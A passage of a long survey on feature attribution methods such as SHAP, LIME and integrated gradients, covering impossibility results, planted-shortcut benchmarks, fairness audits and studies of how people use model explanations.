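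| 1 between ages 30 and 50, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

The model that responds to small changes in age gets an attribution of zero, and the one that doesn't gets 0.5. The attribution depends on the model's scores at ages far from 40, which don't show how its score changes near 40.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary in a range around the person's value and the baseline data include values outside that range. The second is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the person with straight-line pieces further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

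Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. For a spurious feature, the null hypothesis is that the output stays the same when the feature changes by up to δ, and the alternative is that it changes by at least ε. The user sees only the attributions and has to choose. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

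specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat a coin.

The proof uses two models, one that ignores the feature near this person and one that responds to it. Each model's predictions far from the person can be changed until the feature's attribution is zero in both. The user sees the same number either way, and so rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p.

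For an X-ray model, this means that the model may still use a hospital tag whose pixels get an attribution of zero, and that slightly changing a tag with a large attribution may not change the diagnosis. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not guarantee that a method reveals how the model responds. SHAP has both properties, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

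Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that these failures also occur outside the worst case. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution does not match the direction of the output between 25% and 50% of the time. They also found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on most of the real networks they tried. People can also build misleading models on purpose. Rawal and colleagues report models built on COMPAS data to discriminate by race whose SHAP and LIME attributions mostly pointed to innocuous features.

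Another objection is that SHAP was never meant to predict the effect of small changes. It divides up the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction, and in the age example it does so correctly. I think this defends the mathematics but not how people use it, because anyone who takes a SHAP value of zero for race as a sign that race doesn't matter is making the inference the theorem rules out.

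The theorem does not directly cover race recorded as one of two groups. Its proof is for continuous features, and the researchers expect it to extend to features with more than a few values. But a misleading zero can occur with two values as well. Suppose that a model gives these scores and that the four kinds of people are equally common:

| | Missed a court date | Never missed one |
|---|---|---|
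| Group A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The average score is 0.45. For someone in group A who missed a date, learning only that the person is an A lowers the expected score to 0.35, but learning it when the missed date is already known raises the expected score from 0.4 to 0.5. These effects cancel, so the Shapley value for race is exactly zero, even though changing the person's recorded race to B would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.3. Among people who never missed a date, the Shapley values for race are −0.2 and 0.2, so in this example an auditor who looked at more people would find that the model relies on race.

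Several cases fall outside the theorem. If the model is linear, attributions do recover how it responds to a feature, except that a person with exactly the average value of that feature gets an attribution of zero. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but it can miss the effects of any larger ones. LIME is not complete in the required sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't guarantee that it works. The proof also doesn't cover conditional SHAP values, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for them.

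The dependable escape is to skip attributions and run the model repeatedly with the feature changed. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, the researchers give the chance of detecting a real effect with n random queries as

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

with no false alarms. With L = 1, a 5% range for the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that one changes together, and for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate about 20,000 queries.

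### From one person to a ranking

An auditor rarely wants to read thousands of separate explanations, so software ranks features by the average absolute value of their attributions across people. Absolute values are needed because positive and negative attributions can cancel out. In the neighbourhood example, the conditional value for race is 0.2 for half of the people and −0.2 for the other half, so the ordinary average would be zero.

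Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers, all of whom used such rankings. The researchers then compared several ways of ranking features for a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average attribution but second by range, the gap between its highest and lowest attributions, because it mattered a great deal for a few people. Capital gain ranked third by average but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a much lower average than capital gain (0.43 against 0.73) but was in the top three for 34% of people.

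Averaging attributions can also hide discrimination against a small group. If a model adds 2 points for race to the scores of 5% of defendants and ignores race for everyone else, the average attribution for race may be only about 0.1. A harmless feature that moves everyone's score by 0.3 would rank above it. When Okeson and colleagues showed seven of the developers four different feature rankings for the same model, the developers became less sure that they understood it, which the researchers counted as an improvement. The developers also worried about the time it would take to compare the rankings.

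Splitting a feature across several columns lowers its rank too. If a dataset describes neighbourhood in ten identical columns and the model spreads its weight evenly over them, each column gets a marginal value of 0.05 instead of the 0.5 that a single column would get. A reader who looks only at the top of the list may miss all ten. Summing the values of related columns before ranking would avoid this, but someone has to know which columns are related.

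A feature with a low average attribution can still affect a model's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model whose output clearly depends on a feature, even though that feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every possible case in the data. Marginal SHAP values use the model's outputs on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the researchers chose those outputs to cancel the feature's real effect.

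Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, then compute the SHAP values on the shuffled rows. They proved that if a feature's average is zero over all the combinations this can produce, the feature can be removed without changing the model's output, and that a small average means a small effect. In the neighbourhood example, race would have an average of zero, so a developer could delete it without changing any scores. The model would still give a 1 to 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

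## Do explanation methods find a spurious feature planted in a model?

The examples in the previous section prove that an attribution can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens with the networks people train. To measure that, researchers need a model that they already know relies on a particular feature. They can make one by planting a marker in the training data that predicts the label, training a model on that data, and confirming that the model uses the marker. They then check whether an explanation points to the marker.

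The answer depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer may want to confirm a suspicion that an X-ray model uses the hospital tag, find a problem nobody has thought of, or decide which of two models is fairer.

### How to be sure that the model uses the marker

Planting a marker that predicts the label perfectly does not ensure that the model relies on it, because the model may also have learned the real task. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. But the benchmark assumed that a model trained to recognise backgrounds would also use a foreground object that was correlated with the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that such a model could ignore the object and still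 predict every label correctly.

Their own solution is to make the labels impossible to predict from the original photographs. They labelled bird photographs by coin toss, then altered only those labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark. A model's expected accuracy from the birds alone is at most 50%, so one that gets over 95% of the test photographs right must be using the alteration. More generally, if the researchers keep each true label with probability r and flip it otherwise, the expected accuracy without the planted feature is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

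In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) compared two models instead. They put made-up words into copies of ordinary texts, such as film reviews, and let those words determine the label. Models trained on the originals plus these copies scored at least 99.7% on new texts altered in the same way. Models trained only on the originals scored 50% on them, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

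Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a model relied on the marker by adding it to new images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the target class. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then moved to the target class. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85. In their arthritis example, described earlier, adding a tag to 200 such X-rays would then change more than 170 diagnoses. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and every marker in the study.

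All of these markers are artificial. *SpurBreast* (Won, 2025) plants a correlation without altering any image, by selecting breast MRI scans for the training set so that a patient trait such as ethnicity correlates with the tumour label. This is closer to how a protected attribute gets into a real model. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes everything synthetic, so the right answer is known for certain, but the test is much simpler than real data.

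### Confirming a suspected feature

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, a tag reading "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

They then used four methods to draw attributions as heat maps over the images. Two, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, appeared in the previous section. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network.

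The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's heat map for a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the marker. It uses a standard index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The false alarm measure compares the heat maps of a normal and a spurious model for the same marked image. A high value is bad, because it means the explanation looks much the same whether or not the model uses the marker. These are the results for hand X-rays:

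| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal measure | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Blur, known-signal measure | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Tag, false alarm measure | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal model's map against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The methods detected the tag fairly well and the blur poorly. On the knee and dog images, the known-signal values ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The researchers report that the stripe's results were similar to the tag's.

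The bottom row is more worrying because those models ignore the tag, yet their heat maps still resemble the ideal map for a model that uses it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched that ideal map better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71), so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it.

That reversal might instead come from a flaw in the similarity index. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested the measures on artificial explanations for a task of telling hearts from ovals. A perfect heat map scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and pure noise scored 0.965, so the measure barely distinguished them. But Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity close to zero for two random images, so the teams probably computed the index differently, and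 it is unclear how far the criticism applies to the original numbers.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that are not feature attributions. Concept activation uses examples of a concept collected by the user, such as images with a tag, to estimate how sensitive a class's score is to that concept inside the network. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, missed the blur, and was less prone to false alarms. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a tagged image, the spurious model's list contained more tagged images. Both methods depend on the user thinking of the tag, or at least choosing a tagged image to look at.

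Zhou and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of all attribution that falls where the planted change could be. The share should be close to 100% in their models, because nothing else predicts the label. They trained 100 models on images with planted watermarks or changes to blur, brightness, hue or pixel noise, and 70 of the models passed 95% accuracy. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would have put 40%. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had led to a negative prediction. This matters in a hospital, where predicting no disease when a tag is missing could be half of what the model has learned.

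Results on text range from nearly perfect to useless. For each text with one or two planted words, Bastings and colleagues took the same number of words from the top of the explanation method's ranking and measured what share of them were the planted ones. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The ranges below cover three datasets and three kinds of planted rule: a single word, a word that counts only if another word is also present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label.

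| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.20–0.60 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline for BERT | – | 0.47–0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

The top two rows use the same gradients but summarize them differently. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the gradient has a value for each of them. Averaging these values lets positive and negative ones cancel, while taking the length of the gradient vector counts both. On BERT, using the length found nearly every planted word, while averaging missed more than half. Integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros did no better on BERT than gradient times input.

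A method that worked with an easy rule also didn't always work with a harder one. Gradient times input found the planted word every time in the LSTM when the rule involved one word, but its score fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the word mattered only if a second word was also present. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

Attention weights, which a network computes to set how much each word adds to its summary of a text, did worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, and because the labels were random, it must have used the articles to predict them. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, got only 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over 11 training runs).

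Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before explaining the real model, a developer train one that has to use a known feature and check whether the chosen method highlights it. This is better advice than any ranking of methods, because the results changed so much with the network and even with the way of summarising a gradient. The test covers only the kinds of feature that the developer plants.

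These tests are several years old and used networks much smaller than today's language models. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested hate speech detection in newer models, including Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced words for one racial, gender or religious group in a comment with words for another, rather than planting a feature, and recorded how much the model's probability changed. They then checked whether the identity words had larger attributions in comments where the probability changed more.

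The better methods generally found the planted feature. The best results came from the length of the gradient and from occlusion, which removes a word and records how the output changes. Occlusion's success is not surprising, because removing the word "Muslim" is similar to replacing it with "Christian". Neither experiment can find reliance on words missing from the researchers' list of identity terms, so this too tests for a feature someone already suspects.

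Attributions also did better than asking a language model which predictions relied on bias. Among 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B on comments that mention race, the half with the largest gradients for identity words changed by an average of 5.02 percentage points when the researchers swapped the racial group, and the other half changed by 0.09. Qwen3-4B itself flagged 86 of the predictions as relying on bias, and these changed less than the rest (0.065 points against 2.59). GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, flagged 399, which changed by an average of 4.42 points, against 2.35 for the rest. Part of the gradients' advantage may come from the model's confidence, because when a model is almost certain, altering any word tends to change its probability very little, and the gradient of that probability is also small.

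### Attributions for a feature the model never learned

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines false alarms, in which an explanation credits a feature the model never learned to use. The researchers suspect that explanation methods work partly backwards, crediting whatever goes along with the output. To test this, they introduced a misleading feature only after training. In one task, a network learned to tell circles from squares, and the researchers then added a bright pixel to the corner of every test image of a square. In a text task, they inserted the word "peach" into 95% of the positive sentences. Since the network had no chance to learn that the pixel or the word meant anything, a good explanation should ignore it.

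They combine two quantities into an inversion score:

inversion score = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when the feature is altered. F is high when the features with large attributions are the ones that affect the output most. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

For a small neural network on tabular data, adding the misleading feature raised SHAP's score from 0.26 to 0.42 and lowered the similarity between its attributions and the features' true importance from 0.88 to 0.83. The score rose for every method and model the researchers tried, although for LIME on text it rose only from 0.580 to 0.585. Their remedy, which shrinks attributions that fluctuate when the input changes slightly, reduced these rises by 1.8 percentage points on average.

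I doubt that this shows what it is meant to show. In a linear model, altering a feature changes its contribution and the output by the same amount, so R is 1, its worst value, even though the attribution is exactly right. Occlusion measures the actual change in output, so it has to give zero to a feature that doesn't affect the output. Yet its score on the same small network rose from 0.27 to 0.43, about as much as SHAP's. The network may have responded to the added feature, since a bright corner pixel can affect the output even if no training image had one. In that case, some attribution was correct. The score may instead rise for other reasons. Measuring the output with and without the pixel, as the spurious score does, would help show which explanation is right.

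Adebayo and colleagues had checked that the normal models did not react to the tag, so the false alarms they found are stronger evidence, despite the doubts about their index.

### Finding a feature that nobody suspects

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one, where a heat map has no tag to highlight. The only clue would be something else odd in the map. To check for such clues, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of spurious and normal models on unmarked images. High similarity on this unknown-signal measure means the explanation doesn't reveal the problem.

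Guided backpropagation, the best method for confirming the tag, scored 0.75 here on hand X-rays with models that relied on the tag. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. The researchers conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown signal, which is reasonable for guided backpropagation. But the other three scores count as weak similarity on the paper's scale, so those heat maps did differ. We can't tell from the scores whether the tag caused the difference, since two normal models trained from different random starting points would also produce somewhat different maps. An engineer who has only one model also has no normal model to compare it with.

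The same paper therefore asked people. The 200 participants looked at dog breed classifiers and rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), how likely they would be to recommend each one for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers randomly chose some participants to receive an explicit warning about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

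| Explanation shown | Unwarned, normal model | Unwarned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For a spurious model, the median fell below the midpoint only in the group that was given both a warning and concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from this that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for.

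The median ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations. Unwarned people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the spurious model a 3, one point lower than the normal model, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations apparently made some people hesitate, but a hospital could easily go ahead with a model that its engineers rated 3. People who saw influential training images gave every model a median rating of 3, which looks like general caution rather than detection of the spurious feature. The warning didn't change the medians for heat maps.

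Cardozo and colleagues tested whether explanations contain any trace of the problem, visible or not. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to predict, from a single explanation, which kind of model it came from. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind for training and from the other 30 of each for testing. The classifier's test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 50% is chance.

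In theory, the best possible classifier's average loss, in bits, equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. The researchers report accuracy instead because their classifiers rarely came close enough to that loss. The ranges below cover a planted square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
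|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

All of these did better than chance. More surprisingly, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on heat maps of three-dimensional shapes that lacked the artefact and were not in the class the artefact marked. The researchers could see nothing in those maps from which a person could tell that anything was wrong.

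So learning a shortcut can leave traces across the whole model, and Adebayo and colleagues were too broadly pessimistic about what explanations contain. But this doesn't give the engineer a way to find the tag. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models that relied on the same artefact, so the signal was unknown only in that nobody had described it in words. Someone with a single suspicious X-ray model would need to guess the artefact, plant it in dozens of other models, and hope that the traces look alike. Once they had a guess, it would be easier to paste the artefact onto some images and see whether the diagnosis changes.

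Some newer work searches for misleading cues without requiring the user to guess what they are. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) presents a method for networks that divide an image into small patches. The method removes one patch at a time and records the effect. If the patches that matter lie outside a box drawn around the object, the model is probably using something other than the object. The user needs to know only where the object is. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, networks with the same architecture differed substantially in how much they relied on patches outside the box, depending on how they were trained. The method would presumably miss a cue on the object itself, and it might miss a blur or tint spread across many patches.

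For text, Ravuru and Srivastava search the training data before they look at the model under study. They give a language model small batches of unlabeled examples and ask it for surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. For each pattern, the language model also writes short code that checks whether a text contains it, so the researchers can find every occurrence. They used this method to choose the patterns for the editing tests described earlier. It can suggest patterns that no person suspected, but it misses any that the language model doesn't propose or can't express as a rule.

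### Choosing the fairer model

A developer with several candidate models might want to pick the one with the smallest attributions for race. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with seven versions of BERT and four ways of prompting each language model, most of them designed to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average attribution for identity words on one set of comments, then compared this with a ranking by how much predictions changed on a second set when they swapped the group mentioned. No attribution method predicted the second ranking as consistently well as doing the swap on the first set. For the language models, the swap test predicted that ranking exactly, though this is limited evidence because there were only four versions to rank. The swap test also often took less computation.

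So the same attributions identified biased predictions within a model but did not reliably identify the less biased model. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how attributions behave, so a value of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in two different models. Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem.

Different explanation methods can also rank models differently. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict high income from three sets of US census data. They compared the gap between men and women in the share of favourable predictions with the results of three explanation methods for sex. For LIME and SHAP, the table gives the difference between men's and women's average attributions for sex, among people with a favourable prediction. DiCE looks for a small change to a person's data that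 would reverse an unfavourable prediction, and its column shows how much more often that change included sex for women than for men.

| Data | Gap in favourable predictions | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, 1994 | 16.5 points | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 points |
| California, 2023 | 10.8 points | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 points |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 25.6 points | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 points |

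All three methods indicate that sex counted against women, so any of them would have confirmed a suspicion of bias. But only LIME ranks the three models in the same order as the gap does. The 1994 model looks the least biased by SHAP and the most biased by DiCE. The comparison isn't a strict test, because the gap also reflects reliance on features other than sex.

The same study shows how this could mislead someone choosing between two models. When the researchers retrained the 1994 model without the sex column, its attribution for sex disappeared, but the gap between men and women fell only from 16.5 points to 15.2. SHAP attributions rose for marital status and for a column recording a person's relationship to others in the household, which both correlate strongly with sex in these data. Removing the sex column from the Louisiana model halved the gap, to 12.9 points. A developer who compared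 only the attributions for sex would have seen the same improvement in both models.

A developer can also train a model to have small attributions for identity words. Wang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalized large attributions for these words, which often made the hate speech models fairer without much loss of accuracy. But attention-based explanations then became much worse at identifying the remaining biased predictions, particularly in models whose penalty had used attention. Occlusion and most methods based on the length of the gradient still worked.

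## What must a person already know for an explanation to help?

Engineers who see a heat map highlight a hospital tag can object because they already know that a tag has nothing to do with arthritis. The heat map doesn't contain that information. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) made a formal argument for this dependence on prior knowledge in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, using the word "Chicago" and race as two of their examples.

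### The true rule, the model's rule and the error

The framework has three parts. The true rule, f, gives the correct label for each case, such as whether a review really is fake. The model's rule, g, gives the prediction. The error, z, marks the cases where they differ:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

A person has their own idea, which may be mistaken, of the right answer in a case, what the model will predict, and whether that prediction is wrong. Researchers can test these ideas by asking the person about each one. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with experiments on people and knew of no numerical measure of understanding outside these three.

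Someone can understand one part without the others. A reader who has memorised that a model counts "my" and "Chicago" towards "fake" may guess its output well without knowing when it is wrong. People also need different parts. A judge mainly wants the true rule, a defendant who plans to appeal wants the error, and an auditor wants to compare the model's rule and its errors with the law. If there are only two labels and the reader can see the prediction, judging the case and judging the prediction are the same task, because a wrong "fake" means "genuine".

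In some tasks, people already know the answer, usually because human judgement defines the label, as in sorting articles by topic. Chen and colleagues call these emulation tasks. In discovery tasks, such as predicting reoffending or spotting fake reviews, people don't know the true rule. Many tasks fall between the two.

This helps explain why LIME worked so well on the newsgroup posts described earlier. Readers could already tell a post about atheism from one about Christianity, so once they saw that the model relied on a header word, they could work out that it would fail on posts without that header.

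### What an explanation can and cannot add

The first theorem covers cases where the person doesn't see the prediction. Someone who sees only the input has no information about what this particular model does with it. An explanation computed from the model contains some of that information, so it can improve the person's guess about the output. The theorem describes what is possible for someone who uses the information fully, and real readers may gain less.

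In the second theorem, the person does see the prediction. An explanation derived only from the model then cannot further improve their understanding of the true rule or of the error unless they bring knowledge of the task. In an emulation task, they already know the answer, so they have nothing more to learn about that case. In a discovery task, the explanation is calculated from the input and the model's rule, without the correct label. Chen and colleagues also assume that the prediction is the best the model can offer, so nothing inside the model could correct it. A person with no knowledge of the task can then do no better than follow the model.

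In one thought experiment, an alien who knows no human language has to sort texts by topic. The explanation highlights "basketball" in a text that the model labels as sport. The alien learns that the model connects this string with that label, but it cannot tell whether the connection makes sense, and it would have no more reason to object if the highlighted word were "the".

The second theorem is limited because a yes-or-no prediction does not show how close the decision was. Suppose a model labels two reviews as fake, one with a probability of 51% and the other with 99%, and that these probabilities are accurate. Seeing the probabilities gives the alien no reason to change either label, so its accuracy cannot rise. But it now knows which prediction is more likely to be wrong and which review to send to an expert. For this, the alien must know that the probabilities are reliable, which requires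 knowing about the model's record, not about hotels. Attributions can also suggest that a decision was close when the weights for and against a label nearly cancel.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, analyse the opposite extreme, a perfect reasoner who has all the inputs and the prediction, and knows how often each combination occurs with each outcome. An explanation does not help this reasoner either, because it is calculated from things the reasoner already has. Explanations can help people between these extremes, who know something relevant but would not have thought to apply it, or could not have extracted it from the inputs unaided.

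### Is a prediction that rests on "Chicago" or race more likely to be wrong?

Chen and colleagues describe two judgements that people can make about an explanation. The first is relevance, or whether the model uses the right information. They write that people recognise that "Chicago" should not be used to detect fake reviews, nor race to predict reoffending, so a prediction that relies on either may be more likely to be wrong. The second is mechanism, or whether the model uses the information in the right way. For example, someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely will distrust a model that treats education as increasing the risk.

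Whether that conclusion is justified depends on facts that the explanation doesn't contain. The earlier two-feature model, whose prediction always follows the spurious feature, is an example.

| | Accuracy while the spurious link holds | Accuracy once the link has vanished |
|---|---|---|
| The two features agree | 97% | 80% |
| The two features conflict | 69% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues are right that a prediction is less reliable when it follows the spurious feature against the core one, as both columns show. But while the link holds, such a prediction is still right 69% of the time, so a reader who rejects it will usually be wrong. Once the link has vanished, rejecting it is right four times out of five. The explanation looks the same in both situations, so the reader has to know from another source whether the link still holds.

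Readers who overrule the model whenever they see "Chicago" highlighted will probably do worse than the model on new Chicago reviews collected in the same way. The cue fails in other cities, but highlights may not reveal this, because most of the fakes that the model missed there presumably didn't contain the word.

Later in the paper, Chen and colleagues imagine telling readers that the model is 90% accurate when it uses "Chicago". That figure would settle the question in favour of trusting the prediction, because it comes from comparing predictions with the correct labels. An explanation derived from the model alone lacks this information. Besides treating the word as a warning, they suggest it might teach people something new about how impostors write.

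Race raises a different problem, because a model's use of it may be unlawful but is not a sign that a prediction is inaccurate. Suppose that 100 people in group A and 100 in group B have identical records apart from race, and that 60% of the As and 40% of the Bs reoffend. A model that predicts that every A and no B will reoffend is right for 120 of the 200 people, or 60%. Any rule that ignores race has to treat all 200 alike, so it is right for only 50%. Someone who reverses each of the model's predictions because it rests on race will be right for only 40%.

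Now suppose that 80% of each group reoffend, and that police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in group A but only half of those in group B. The recorded rates are again 60% and 40%, and the model again matches the records 60% of the time. But it is right about what people actually did only 50% of the time, whereas flagging everyone would be right 80% of the time. In this case the model's reliance on race is associated with error, but only a reader who knows how policing differs between the groups could tell.

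People who object to a model's use of race on legal or moral grounds need to know only the law and the model's rule. The first theorem shows that a faithful explanation can help them learn the rule.

### Taking people's intuitions away

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles that gave only age and education, and each profile came with a prediction and one highlighted feature. Every profile described either a person in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or a person in their late forties who had left education after middle school. The researchers wrote the predictions and highlights themselves instead of using a real model, so they could control how well these matched ordinary expectations.

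For 106 of the participants, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B" and replaced their values with numbers such as 0.85. They agreed with the model's prediction 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues call this over-reliance, which is odd given their own theorem, since a person who knows nothing about the task can do no better than follow the model. The profiles also had no true incomes, so the experiment measured agreement with the model, not the quality of people's decisions. The design also produced much of the gap, because half of the predictions contradicted what most people would expect from the person's education.

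The researchers then looked more closely at the 70 people in the named group who believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more.

| Highlighted feature | Prediction fits the person's education | Prediction contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 90.7% agreed | 22.1% agreed |
| Age | 83.6% agreed | 25.0% agreed |

Agreement depended mostly on whether people would have made the same prediction themselves. Changing the highlighted feature while keeping the prediction the same moved agreement by 7 points in one comparison and 3 in the other. The researchers tested the 7-point difference and found it statistically significant. Explanations that match people's intuitions therefore increase agreement, but the prediction had a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test the theorems directly.

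Explanations can also raise people's accuracy without giving them anything to reason about. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews and found that randomly highlighted words raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for the real highlights.

### How people decide to overrule a model

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by a different team, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), gives a closer view of this reasoning. The researchers asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud as they made judgments. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's predictions. Eight of the cases came with LIME attributions, and the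 other eight came with the two most similar training cases, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer.

Participants overruled the model for three kinds of reason. Some already had a strong view of the answer, like the person who ignored the model because they knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Others disagreed with how it weighed the features. A third group saw signs that the model was unreliable, such as wrong predictions on both of the similar cases. Some participants discounted predictions when the attribution gave gender a high weight, because models can be biased. They were making the relevance judgement, but the study doesn't report whether the predictions they discounted for that reason were wrong.

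| | Alone | With attributions | With similar cases | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

The attributions were most harmful when the model was wrong. Across the two tasks, participants judged 31 of 78 such cases correctly on their own, but only 16 after seeing the prediction and attribution. When the explanation showed similar cases instead, the number fell only from 38 to 34. Because every prediction came with an explanation, the study cannot show how much of the first drop came from the attribution. The difference between the two kinds of explanation is more informative, though the sample was small.

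Similar cases gave people true answers, which, by the second theorem, explanations derived only from the model cannot provide. In 23 judgements, the model had been wrong about both similar cases, and each time it was wrong about the new case too. Participants got 20 of the 23 right.

The attributions also contained a clue about errors, but few people noticed it. When the weights for and against the prediction nearly cancelled, the model was wrong in 41 of 64 judgements, compared with 37 of 144 otherwise. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, so these rates are higher than they would be in normal use. At the income model's usual accuracy of 81%, the same pattern would mean an error rate of about 38% for the balanced explanations and 13% for the rest. Someone with no other information would still do best to follow the model, but would know which predictions to check.

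Ease of use was a poor guide to which explanation helped. Of the eleven participants who preferred the attributions, seven did better when shown similar cases instead.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that knowledge of the task is rarely enough, and that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person check the answer. If a model claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the answer by tracing the path. Highlighted words don't let a reader check whether a review is fake, and nothing can confirm today that a defendant will reoffend.

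Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people check the model's prediction, people working with the model did better than either did alone. In 21 others, including every task on fake reviews or reoffending, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three, it did better when people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed checking.

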